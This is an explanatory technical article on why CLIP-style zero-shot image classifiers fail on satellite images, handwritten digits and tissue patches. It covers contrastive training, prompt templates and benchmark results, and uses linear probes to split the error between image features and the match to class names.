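# Why zero-shot vision models fail on satellite images, handwritten digits and medical patches

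## How a model classifies images without training examples

Zero-shot classification means sorting images into classes that a model is given only by name or description, with no labelled examples from the test dataset. In the older approach, people label thousands of photographs "cat", "dog" and so on, and the model learns only those classes. A zero-shot model works with any list of names the user types in, so the same model can classify pets with one list and aerial photographs with another.

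The method became practical in 2021 with CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions on the web. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. On ImageNet, the standard test of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5%. Researchers now also use the name CLIP for other models built the same way.

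CLIP's accuracy varies widely between datasets. Its weak spots include EuroSAT, a ten-class land-use test made of small satellite images; MNIST, a test of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits; and PatchCamelyon, a test of detecting tumour in microscope patches of lymph-node tissue. Most of the proposed explanations depend on how the model learned and how it picks a class, so this section describes those first.

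### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Before training, the two embeddings are unrelated, and training aims to make the embedding of an image resemble the embedding of its own caption.

The pretraining data were 400 million image–caption pairs from public web sources. To cover a broad range of subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. Each caption was whatever text accompanied the image, and nobody labelled the images specifically for pretraining.

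Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs. The model embeds every image and every caption in the batch and computes the cosine similarity of each image with each caption. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers seen as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.) That makes just over a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs relative to the false ones. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $N$ for the batch size, the quantity to minimise is

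$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term measures how well the model picks out the caption that came with a given image from 32,768 options. The second measures how well it picks out the image that came with a given caption. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

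OpenAI first tried to train a model to write an image's caption. According to OpenAI's announcement of CLIP, matching images to captions was 4 to 10 times more efficient for zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The exact wording of a web caption is close to unpredictable, and a model that only has to match can ignore most of it. The drawback is that training rewards whatever helps the model tell the right caption from thousands of randomly chosen others. Training doesn't involve a fixed set of classes or any particular task.

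### From captions to classes

Turning this into a classifier takes a small trick. Write one sentence per class, such as "a satellite photo of a river", and treat the sentences as candidate captions. Embed the image to get $u$, and embed the sentence for each class $c$ to get $v_c$. Then compute

$$s_c = \frac{u\cdot v_c}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

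where $K$ is the number of classes. The left-hand formula is the cosine similarity. The right-hand one, the softmax, turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest $p_c$ is the answer. In OpenAI's published code the similarities are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01.

Suppose the image shows a green field from above and the user offers three land-use classes. The similarities below are invented.

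| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a satellite photo of pasture land | 0.26 | 26 | 87.6% |
| a satellite photo of a forest | 0.24 | 24 | 11.8% |
| a satellite photo of a river | 0.21 | 21 | 0.6% |

The probabilities in the last column can be checked by dividing $e^{26}$, $e^{24}$ and $e^{21}$ by $e^{26}$, which gives 1, 0.135 and 0.0067. These sum to 1.142, and each class's probability is its number's share of that sum. Without the factor of 100, the three probabilities would have been 34.1%, 33.4% and 32.4%. The order is the same because the temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but never which class ranks first.

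Small differences in similarity can decide the prediction. If a different wording raised the forest sentence's similarity from 0.24 to 0.27, the model would choose forest with a probability of 73%. Real outputs show similarly small differences. In an example on OpenAI's code page, CLIP gives one small photograph a probability of 65.31% for "snake" and 12.29% for "turtle", which means the two similarities differed by about 0.017 before the softmax.

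The probabilities also add up to 1 for any picture, so if the model compares a photograph of a teapot with the three land-use sentences, one of them will still get the highest probability. A probability of 88% means that the sentence fits much better than the others on the list, but it may still fit poorly.

### The sentence around the name

The prompt template is the fixed part of the sentence, with a gap for the class name. Radford and colleagues used one because web captions are rarely a single word, so "river" alone is an unusual input for the text encoder. On ImageNet, the template "a photo of a {class}" raised accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names. A template can also state what kind of image to expect. For EuroSAT, OpenAI's file *Prompts for Image Classification* has three near-identical templates, such as "a centered satellite photo of {class}", and long class names, such as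 "residential buildings or homes or apartments".

Using several templates at once helps further. The user embeds the class name in each template, averages the resulting embeddings, and compares the image with the average:

$$\bar v_c = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} v_{t(c)}$$

$T$ is the set of templates, and $v_{t(c)}$ is the embedding of template $t$ with class name $c$ filled in. The usual method, as *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes, then rescales the average to length 1. Without that step, a class whose templates produced scattered embeddings would have a shorter average and would score lower for a reason unrelated to the image.

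On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues averaged the class embeddings from 80 templates, which raised accuracy by another 3.5 points over a single template. Across 36 datasets, using templates and averaging them improved results by almost 5 points on average over bare class names. They found this gain similar to that from quadrupling the model's computing power. The method adds very little computation because the class embeddings need computing only once.

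Newer models still benefit from prompt templates, but the gain is smaller. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model from 2025, on ImageNet. Bare class names gave 83.38% accuracy, the best single template gave 84.53%, and averaging seven templates gave 85.03%. One of the seven, "a origami {class}", scored only 79.94% alone but still improved the averaged result. Volkov and colleagues also calculated that using the correct answers to pick the best template for each class would raise accuracy to 89.96%. This is no longer zero-shot, but it shows how much phrasing can affect accuracy.

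An average gain is a poor guide to any one dataset or model. *Meta-Prompting with Open-Source Language Models* (Promponas, Baltzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a single satellite template with ten handwritten ones on EuroSAT. With the ten templates, accuracy rose from 39.25% to 48.03% for a small version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), but only from 62.97% to 63.34% for a larger version (ViT-L/14). It fell from 38.35% to 34.47% for the small version of RemoteCLIP, a variant specialised for aerial and satellite images. A low zero-shot score may therefore be partly due to an unlucky choice of template, and there is no rule for predicting how much.

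With multimodal language models such as GPT and Gemini, which answer in text, the user instead shows the model an image and asks what it is. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of asking: an open question, whose answer the tester matches to the nearest class name; a multiple-choice question with a few options; and a prompt that lists every class. GPT-4o's accuracy on the paper's ImageNet images was 70.92% with the open question and 75.40% with the full list.

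### What to compare a score with

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With $K$ equally common classes, chance is $1/K$, or 50% for PatchCamelyon, about 10% for EuroSAT and MNIST, and 0.1% for ImageNet. A score of 60% would therefore be respectable on EuroSAT but poor on PatchCamelyon. A rough correction is to divide the model's gain over chance by the largest possible gain. For a score of 60%, this gives (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 56%, with ten classes and (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20%, with two.

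Radford and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with few-shot classifiers, which get a handful of labelled examples per class. On average over their datasets, zero-shot CLIP did as well as a classifier trained on the same embeddings with four labelled images per class. Their explanation is that a single picture is an ambiguous way to specify a class, because a photograph of a dog on a beach could be an example of "dog", "beach" or "sunny day". A name identifies the class directly, provided that the model has learned what the name refers to.

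On everyday photographs, class names can help a model much more than four labelled images per class. Volkov and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to give each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a set of labelled ImageNet images. Accuracy was 46.57% with one labelled image per class, 73.42% with ten and 82.59% with a hundred. The method needed between 250 and 500 images per class to match the roughly 85% that the same model reached from names alone. Nearest-neighbour voting is a crude way to use a small number of examples, so this comparison probably overstates the value of the names, but they clearly helped a lot.

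The linear probe uses all the available labels. The experimenter freezes the image encoder, embeds every labelled training image, and fits a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) to the embeddings. For each class, this classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, then picks the class with the largest sum. Because the classifier is so simple, it can succeed only if the embeddings already separate the classes fairly cleanly. Radford and colleagues preferred it to retraining the whole model because retraining can mask what the model failed to learn in pretraining. On ImageNet, a linear probe raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 10 points over the zero-shot result.

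The zero-shot classifier, like the probe, is a linear classifier on the image embeddings. It uses the embeddings of the class sentences as its weights, while the probe learns its weights from labelled images. When the probe does well and the zero-shot classifier does badly on the same test, the image embeddings capture the differences between the classes, but the sentence embeddings are poor weights for telling the classes apart.

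### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" is older than CLIP and used to apply more strictly, to models that could recognise categories they had never seen in training. In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013), Richard Socher and colleagues trained a model on labelled images with certain classes held out, trucks and cats in their main illustration. The model learned to place images near the matching words in a space of word meanings derived from text, and could then place a picture of a cat near "cat" without having seen a cat in training. The survey *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) still defined the task as identifying classes "without any observed data".

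Radford and colleagues acknowledge using "zero-shot" in a broader sense, for performance on datasets the model never trained on. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled training set, but its training data did include captioned photographs of cats. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, describe the change in meaning as a move from unseen classes to unseen tasks. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues kept to the strict sense in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), and argued that CLIP's results do not qualify because the concepts in the tests are largely present in its pretraining data.

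The dispute over "zero-shot" is partly about terminology, but the definition affects how to interpret a failure. If a model that is zero-shot in the strict sense does badly on handwritten digits, it has never seen one and has failed to generalise to something new, which is not very surprising. In CLIP's sense, the model may have seen ten such images or a hundred thousand, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. More data might fix the problem if the model saw almost none, but if it saw plenty, the cause must be something else, perhaps the captions or the class names. A high score is just as hard to interpret, since doing well on cats is no evidence that the model could recognise an animal absent from the web.

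CLIP's results do not quite meet even the looser standard. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that, while developing the model, they repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, which often had thousands of labelled examples. Someone with a new task and no labels could not do this, and might well get lower scores.

Mehta and Harchaoui also compare a zero-shot classifier with an ideal one that learns directly from labelled images, and prove that the gap in error has three parts. "Prompt bias" is the mismatch between the class sentences and the training and test data. "Residual dependence" is the error added by going through language, which vanishes only if a caption contains everything the image could reveal about the class. Estimation error comes from having finitely many training pairs and prompts. Adding more pairs and prompts reduces estimation error, but doesn't help the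 model learn a class distinction that captions leave out.

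## What the tests on satellite images, digits and tissue patches found

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford and colleagues, reports CLIP's zero-shot scores on 27 datasets. Many contain ordinary photographs of pets, food, cars or birds. This section focuses on four others: two of images taken from above, one of handwritten digits and one of tissue patches. The images differ a lot from one another, which affects how to interpret the scores.

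### The test images

| Test | What the images show | Size in pixels | Classes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Land seen by satellite | 64 × 64 | 10 | about 10% |
| RESISC45 | Places and objects seen from above | 256 × 256 | 45 | 2.2% |
| MNIST | Single handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | 10 | about 10% |
| PatchCamelyon | Stained lymph-node tissue | 96 × 96 | 2 | 50% |

EuroSAT's images come from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission. Each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, so each image covers 640 by 640 metres, and a motorway is two or three pixels wide. The classes are annual crops, permanent crops, pasture, herbaceous vegetation, forest, rivers, seas and lakes, highways, industrial areas and residential areas. Several of these look like patches of green and brown that differ mainly in texture.

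RESISC45 takes its images from Google Earth, and each pixel in the sharpest ones spans about 20 centimetres of ground. Individual aeroplanes, ships and tennis courts are visible at that scale, and many of the 45 classes are named after such objects. The set is therefore much closer to everyday photography than EuroSAT, even though both count as satellite tests.

Each MNIST image shows one white handwritten digit centred on a black background. American census employees and high-school students wrote the digits. PatchCamelyon's patches come from microscope scans of lymph-node sections. Each patch is about a tenth of a millimetre across and shows purple cell nuclei against pink. Half the patches are labelled "tumour".

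Most of CLIP's image encoders accept images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to enlarge smaller ones. An MNIST digit becomes eight times as wide and tall, and a EuroSAT image three and a half times. Enlarging adds no detail, so the model receives a large, blurry image.

### CLIP's scores in 2021

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with logistic regression on the features of ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's labels. For each dataset, this supervised baseline learned from the labelled training images, while CLIP got only the class names. CLIP still did better on 16 of the 27 datasets.

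CLIP won by more than 20 points on car models and types of food, and by 14.5 points on Kinetics700, a test of recognising human actions, here from a single video frame. It lost by more than 10 points on flower species and aircraft models. Radford and colleagues suspect that these differences mostly reflect how much material on each subject CLIP's pretraining data and ImageNet contained.

They also list the tests on which CLIP was notably weak: EuroSAT, RESISC45, PatchCamelyon, German traffic signs, counting objects in computer-generated scenes (CLEVR), and judging the distance to the nearest car (KITTI). The table below gives the zero-shot accuracy of two CLIP models on these tests, on MNIST and on ImageNet. ViT-L/14 has an image encoder with twice as many layers as ViT-B/16, and both were trained on the same 400 million pairs. The last column shows the larger model's accuracy after the rough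 correction for chance described earlier. The correction treats all classes as equally common, which is only approximately true for some of the tests.

| Test | Classes | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Share of possible gain (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.6% | 75.3% | 75% |
| MNIST | 10 | 56.0% | 87.2% | 86% |
| RESISC45 | 45 | 65.5% | 71.6% | 71% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 54.1% | 59.9% | 55% |
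| Traffic signs | 43 | 43.3% | 50.3% | 49% |
| PatchCamelyon | 2 | 48.1% | 58.8% | 18% |
| Counting objects | 8 | 23.4% | 24.3% | 13% |
| Distance to nearest car | 4 | 44.0% | 23.1% | below zero |

PatchCamelyon is the clearest failure of the four main tests. Random guessing would score about 50%, and the larger model scored only 58.8%. The smaller model, ViT-B/16, scored below 50%. With 32,768 test patches, luck would rarely move a random guesser's score by more than about half a percentage point, so ViT-B/16 probably had a slight tendency to swap the two classes. The margin for luck is somewhat wider than this calculation suggests, though, because patches from the same slide resemble one another.

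RESISC45 is a much milder case. Its corrected score is close to ImageNet's, and it belongs on the list mainly because the baseline with labels did clearly better. EuroSAT should be easier because it has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, but CLIP's accuracy on it is almost 12 points lower. Both datasets show the ground from above, so that viewpoint can't be the whole explanation for the low accuracy on EuroSAT.

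Radford and colleagues point out that people with no special training can reliably count objects, recognise traffic signs and classify satellite images, so CLIP has obvious room for improvement on these tasks. They also question whether a zero-shot test is meaningful for a task such as spotting a tumour in a lymph node, which almost nobody can do without being taught. A fairer test might give the model a few labelled examples, as a trainee pathologist would get.

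### Digits and the raw-pixel baseline

CLIP scores higher on MNIST than on ImageNet, but MNIST is too easy for that score to count as a success. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with logistic regression on raw pixels, which they call one of the simplest possible machine learning baselines. This method uses no neural network and has no built-in representation of shape. It works like a linear probe, but on the image's 784 brightness values instead of an embedding.

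The baseline got 92.5% of the test digits right. CLIP's best model, a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images (336 by 336 pixels), got 88.4%. On the 10,000 test images, the baseline made about 750 errors and CLIP made about 1,160.

The comparison favours the baseline, which had 60,000 labelled digits to learn from, while CLIP had none. But the result is still odd, because CLIP recognises some other kinds of text quite well. It scored 90.0% on IIIT5K, a test of single words cropped from photographs, but got only 51.0% of the full numbers right on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Radford and colleagues found that it did poorly there on repeated digits and on blurry, low-resolution images, and that it was best at recognising digitally rendered text consisting mostly of words.

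Small versions of CLIP also never predict some of the classes. *Enhancing CLIP with CLIP* (2023) measured how often ViT-B/32 predicts each class. On MNIST, the model never predicted six of the ten digits. Since the digits are about equally common, this limits its accuracy to roughly 40%, however well it classifies the other four. It also predicted some classes far too often on RESISC45 and on flower species.

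Overall accuracy doesn't show how a model's errors are spread across the digits. A model could score 40% by being moderately bad at every digit or by recognizing four digits perfectly and missing the other six entirely, and these two problems would need different fixes.

### What a larger model changed

The two columns of scores in the table above show how much a larger model helps. Accuracy on MNIST rose by 31 points, from 56.0% to 87.2%. EuroSAT and RESISC45 improved by about 6 points each, similar to the gain on ImageNet. Counting accuracy rose by less than a point and stayed not far above chance.

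The larger model was far worse than the smaller one at classifying the distance to the nearest car. It scored 23.1%, compared with 44.0%, which is no better than guessing among the four classes. The test set has only 711 images, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 21 points is about 150 images, too large to be sampling noise.

Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to these results. RN50x16, another of OpenAI's CLIP models, has an older image encoder design. It beat ViT-B/16 by 2 points on ImageNet (70.5% against 68.6%) and by 24 points on MNIST (80.0% against 56.0%), but trailed by 14 points on EuroSAT (40.3% against 54.1%). All the models learned from the same images and captions. It would be a mistake to read much into one model's score on one of these tests, because a comparable model from the same team could easily have scored 15 or 20 points higher or lower.

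### A survey of 59 models

Other groups later trained their own models on different data from OpenAI's. In *UniBench*, Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) ran 59 publicly available models, most of them of the CLIP type, on 53 benchmarks with a common procedure. The models had 38 million to 4.3 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The paper reports the median score of all the models on each benchmark.

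On nine of the benchmarks, the median hardly exceeded chance:

- PatchCamelyon
- KITTI, the test of distance to the nearest car
- CLEVR, with its computer-generated scenes
- dSprites, which has simple drawn shapes
- smallNORB, which has toys photographed from many angles
- DMLab, which has views from inside a simulated maze
- Winoground, where the model must match images to captions that use the same words in a different order
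- Rendered SST2, where it must judge whether a sentence from a film review, shown as a picture, is positive
- iNaturalist, which has thousands of species, so that chance is close to zero

Most of these tests require a model to count objects or judge their distance, angle or arrangement. The exceptions are PatchCamelyon and iNaturalist, which require it to identify what the picture shows. The list does not include EuroSAT, RESISC45 or MNIST.

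Three years later, a typical model of this kind still did little better than random guessing on PatchCamelyon, so the weakness was not specific to OpenAI's data.

Al-Tahan and colleagues then examined the effect of training data by comparing models with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, whose training sets differed in size by a factor of 1,000. With more data, scores improved a lot on object recognition and several other groups of tests, but stayed fairly flat on tests of relations between objects and of reasoning, which includes counting and distance. Model size had a similar effect. With the training data fixed at 400 million pairs, going from 86 million to 1 billion parameters improved scores by 3.41% on relations and reasoning and by 17.4% on the other types of test.

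This evidence is more relevant to counting and distance than to satellite images and tissue. *UniBench* groups EuroSAT, RESISC45 and PatchCamelyon under non-natural images, together with retinal scans, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. Accuracy for the group as a whole improved with scale. The mean was 54.1%, and the best model, a 4.3-billion-parameter version of EVA-02, reached 74.6%. But these models can classify a drawing of a dog far more easily than a tissue patch, and the drawings probably account for much of that average.

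Text recognition also gained little from scale in the survey, which is hard to reconcile with the 31-point rise on MNIST between two of OpenAI's models. The survey covers many more models, so it better shows what usually happens. Perhaps the smaller OpenAI model was unusually bad at digits, which would also be consistent with RN50x16's score of 80.0%.

Researchers often use ImageNet as a stand-in for general ability. Al-Tahan and colleagues found that models' ImageNet scores correlated weakly or negatively with their scores on 18 of the 53 benchmarks.

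### Checking the MNIST result

All 59 models did worse on MNIST than a two-layer neural network, which gets 99% accuracy. This surprised Al-Tahan and colleagues, who looked for an explanation other than a real weakness in the models.

Confusion between digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, does not explain all of the models' errors. The researchers tested this by counting a prediction as correct if the right digit was among the model's five best guesses. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, and a model that only confused lookalikes should score nearly 100%. The models barely reached 90%, so they ranked the correct digit in the bottom half in roughly one case in ten.

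Another possible cause was a bad prompt. They wrote several sets of templates by hand, some describing the images' black-and-white appearance in detail, and tried each set with the digits as numerals and as words. Spelling out the digits helped. All three combinations that used "seven" ranked above all three that used "7". The best setup combined number words with templates written for them. Even so, the models scored well below much simpler classifiers.

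Neither check accounts for the models' poor results. A shortage of captions that mention digits doesn't seem to explain them either, since *UniBench* found plenty of such captions in a popular training set. The same models also did poorly on SVHN and on two counting tests, so their trouble with numbers extends beyond one old dataset of handwriting.

### Which failures have shrunk

The survey's overall ranking suggested that careful filtering of the training data matters more than quantity. The best models were generally trained on about 2 billion strictly filtered samples, although some others were trained on several times as many. Apple took this approach further with DFN-5B, 5 billion images that a small neural network selected from 43 billion image–text pairs. The model card for a large CLIP-type model trained on this set lists scores for most of the tests discussed so far.

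| Test | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | DFN-5B model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 36.1% | 72.0% | +35.9 |
| Traffic signs | 50.3% | 67.9% | +17.6 |
| Distance to nearest car | 23.1% | 38.3% | +15.2 |
| Counting objects | 24.3% | 36.2% | +11.9 |
| PatchCamelyon | 58.8% | 69.6% | +10.8 |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 84.2% | +8.9 |
| RESISC45 | 71.6% | 75.5% | +3.9 |
| EuroSAT | 59.9% | 60.8% | +0.9 |
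| MNIST | 87.2% | 83.7% | −3.5 |

The two sets of scores come from different teams, whose prompts and test splits may differ, so changes of a few points are not worth interpreting. On EuroSAT, for example, Promponas and colleagues got about 63% from CLIP ViT-L/14 with their own templates, while OpenAI got 59.9%. The apparent EuroSAT gain of 0.9 points is smaller than that difference, so there may have been no progress.

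In 2021, CLIP was also weak at identifying aircraft models. The newer model's larger size and larger, cleaner dataset doubled the score on aircraft photographs, a gain of 36 points, but barely improved the score on 64-pixel images of farmland.

On PatchCamelyon, the newer model achieves 39% of the possible gain over chance, up from 18%. It also scores 71.2% on Camelyon17, a related two-class test with lymph-node patches from several hospitals, so the gain doesn't appear to be specific to one dataset. The model still gets about three patches in ten wrong, compared with five in ten for random guessing. It also beats ViT-L/14 on the distance test, but its score of 38.3% is still below the 44.0% of OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/16.

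On MNIST, the newer model does worse than OpenAI's larger models did, and it is almost 9 points behind logistic regression on raw pixels. This is the most persistent of the failures. A linear probe on the embeddings of OpenAI's best model gets 99.2%, so the cause can't be that the embeddings lack the information needed to tell the digits apart.

Some other models may have less trouble with EuroSAT. OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results*, documentation from an open-source project that distributes CLIP-type models, lists 75.7% for a large EVA-02 model, which would be almost 16 points above CLIP. That figure may be unreliable, because the same documentation lists 82.4% for Apple's model on PatchCamelyon, while Apple's own model card lists 69.6%. For a model trained on DataComp-1B, another filtered web dataset, OpenCLIP lists 79.2% on ImageNet and an average of 66.3% over 38 datasets, but that average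 could include almost any score on digits or tissue.

More recent models score close to one another on RESISC45. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of CLIP-type models trained on 5.4 billion image–text pairs and compared them with their strongest competitors. The table shows some of the paper's scores beside those of the 2021 model.

| Model | Parameters in image encoder | RESISC45 | ImageNet | Aircraft models |
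|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 0.3 billion | 71.6% | 75.3% | 36.1% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 75.7% | 83.5% | 67.8% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 75.9% | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 75.8% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 76.9% | 83.8% | 59.7% |

The four newer models differ in size by a factor of more than 50 and come from several teams that used different data, but their RESISC45 scores are within 1.2 points of each other. From CLIP to the largest Perception Encoder, the error rate fell by 41% on ImageNet but only 15% on RESISC45. Either the same obstacle limits all the models, or the remaining errors are related to the test itself, for example because some classes overlap.

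Results in *Perception Encoder* hint that the final stage of training, rather than more images or a bigger network, improved accuracy on satellite images. Before that stage, the largest model scored 71.8% on RESISC45, practically the same as CLIP in 2021, despite using more than 13 times as many training pairs. The final stage used 22 million videos with detailed, machine-written captions and raised the score to 75.8%, while ImageNet accuracy rose by just 0.2 points. The paper attributes its gains on images in general to the detail and accuracy of those captions, but it did not test this separately for satellite images.

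The newest models have fewer reported results on digits and tissue than on satellite images. The main comparison in *SigLIP 2* (2025) covers ImageNet, several of its variants, ObjectNet (photographs of household objects in unusual positions) and matching images to captions, but includes no satellite, digit or tissue test. The comparison in *Perception Encoder* includes RESISC45 but not EuroSAT, MNIST or PatchCamelyon. These tables show steady progress in nearly every column, but someone using them to choose a model could not tell whether it can classify handwritten digits or tissue patches.

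## Whether the fault lies in the image features or in the match to words

A zero-shot classifier can fail because its image features lack the information that separates the classes, or because the features contain that information but the class sentences don't pick it out. Better class names or more detailed captions could fix the second problem, but the first requires a better image encoder.

### Dividing the error in two

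A linear probe makes it possible to estimate the size of each problem. With $A_{\text{zero}}$ for zero-shot accuracy and $A_{\text{probe}}$ for the probe's accuracy on the same test,

$$1-A_{\text{zero}} = (1-A_{\text{probe}}) + (A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{zero}})$$

The first bracket is the error that remains even when the classifier's weights are trained on labelled images (a probe), so it estimates the error due to the features. The second is the extra error from using class sentences as the weights instead. On MNIST, CLIP's best model scores 88.4% zero-shot and 99.2% with a probe. Of its 11.6 points of zero-shot error, 0.8 come from the features and 10.8 from the match to words.

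The probe is a fair yardstick because both classifiers are linear, as explained earlier. Let $h$ be the image features just before the encoder's last layer, and let the matrix $W$ be that layer, so that the image embedding is $u = Wh$. The comparison with a class sentence $v_c$ then becomes

$$v_c\cdot u = v_c\cdot(Wh) = (W^{\top}v_c)\cdot h$$

Any list of class sentences therefore amounts to one choice of weights on $h$. The probe can use any weights and learns them from labelled images, so with enough labels it should do at least as well as any list of sentences. For this reason, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* treats the probe's accuracy as a rough upper bound on zero-shot accuracy.

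The split is only approximate. OpenAI fitted its probes to $h$, which has 1,024 numbers in the ViT-L/14 model, while the embedding $u$ has 768. If the last layer discards something useful, the formula includes that loss in the part due to the words, even though no change to the class sentences could repair it. The formula also compares only overall rates, although the class sentences may get some images right that the probe gets wrong.

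### The split on each test

The table applies the formula to CLIP ViT-L/14. This model's MNIST score is slightly lower than the one above, which came from the version that takes larger images.

| Test | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Points lost in the features | Points lost in the match to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 83.9% | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| MNIST | 87.2% | 99.2% | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| EuroSAT | 59.9% | 98.2% | 1.8 | 38.3 |
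| RESISC45 | 71.6% | 94.1% | 5.9 | 22.5 |
| Traffic signs | 50.3% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 42.2 |
| PatchCamelyon | 58.8% | 85.8% | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| Counting objects | 24.3% | 57.8% | 42.2 | 33.5 |
| Distance to nearest car | 23.1% | 64.7% | 35.3 | 41.6 |

On ImageNet, about two thirds of the error comes from the image features. But the match to words accounts for 94% of the error on MNIST digits and, for satellite scenes, 96% on EuroSAT and 79% on RESISC45.

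On tissue patches, both the image features and the match to words are at fault. PatchCamelyon loses 14.2 points in the features, so even with perfect class sentences CLIP would misclassify about one patch in seven. That loss is slightly smaller than ImageNet's 16.1 points, but it is more serious because guessing alone would score 50% on PatchCamelyon. After the rough correction for chance, the probe achieves 72% of the possible gain on PatchCamelyon, compared with 98% on EuroSAT.

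Other image networks share this shortfall. Radford and colleagues also fitted probes to dozens of them, many trained on labelled photographs without captions, and these scored between about 80% and 86% on PatchCamelyon. Features learned mostly from everyday pictures seem to miss part of what distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue. Some of the remaining error may instead come from the patches themselves, which may sometimes be too small to tell the two apart.

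The two kinds of loss can also change separately. Zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was 31 points higher with CLIP ViT-L/14 than with the smaller ViT-B/16, but probe accuracy rose only from 99.0% to 99.2%. Both models' features separated the digits almost perfectly, so nearly all of the improvement was in the match to words. On the distance test, the larger model's zero-shot score fell by 21 points and its probe score by only 3, so that loss was also mostly in the match to words.

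Changing the training data can also affect zero-shot scores much more than probe scores. OpenAI trained two small CLIP models on equal amounts of data, one on photographs from Flickr and the other on a sample of its own web collection. On a test of 102 flower species, the probe scores were 94.4% for the Flickr model and 89.8% for the other, while the zero-shot scores were 48.6% and 21.7%. Radford and colleagues suspect that the Flickr data contained more flowers.

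According to *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), a larger text encoder spreads the image embeddings more evenly, which helps a linear probe. But it often weakens the alignment between images and their captions, which zero-shot classification needs.

### How much a high probe score proves

OpenAI trained its probes on 10,000 labelled images from EuroSAT, 60,000 from MNIST and almost 295,000 from PatchCamelyon. With that many labels, a classifier can find a useful pattern in the features even if no other part of the model uses it, so a high probe score shows only that the information is present.

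The probe's 99.2% on MNIST is weak evidence of good image features, because logistic regression on raw pixels already gets 92.5%. On EuroSAT, image networks trained only on ImageNet's labels also reached about 98% with a probe, so its ten classes are easy to separate with almost any decent features. The RESISC45 result is stronger evidence, because the probe reached 94.1% with only 70 labelled images for each of the 45 classes.

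A classifier trained on labels also learns what the makers of a test meant by each class. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025), which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on satellite images, notes that models reach accuracies in the 90s on EuroSAT after fine-tuning but do much worse zero-shot. It suggests that some classes are hard to distinguish without prior information. Some of the accuracy lost in matching images to words may therefore come from class names that don't fully describe the classes, and a person given only the names might lose some of that accuracy too.

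A low probe score is not conclusive either. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether an image encoder's output shows which colour belongs to which shape. A method that first selected the relevant parts of the image recovered this information, while averaging over the whole image with the same encoder worked poorly in cluttered scenes. CLIP's features for tissue patches might likewise contain more information than a linear probe can extract.

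### One labelled image per class

A probe trained on very few labels gives better evidence because it is unlikely to pick up obscure patterns. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier on CLIP's features needs to match zero-shot CLIP. They fitted classifiers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class and with the full training set, then interpolated between the results.

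A classifier trained on CLIP's image features needed a median of 5.4 labelled images per class to match zero-shot CLIP. It needed 16 on ImageNet, and the highest estimate for any dataset was 184. On EuroSAT and the flower test, zero-shot CLIP, which works from class names, did worse than a classifier trained on one labelled image per class, or ten satellite images in total for EuroSAT.

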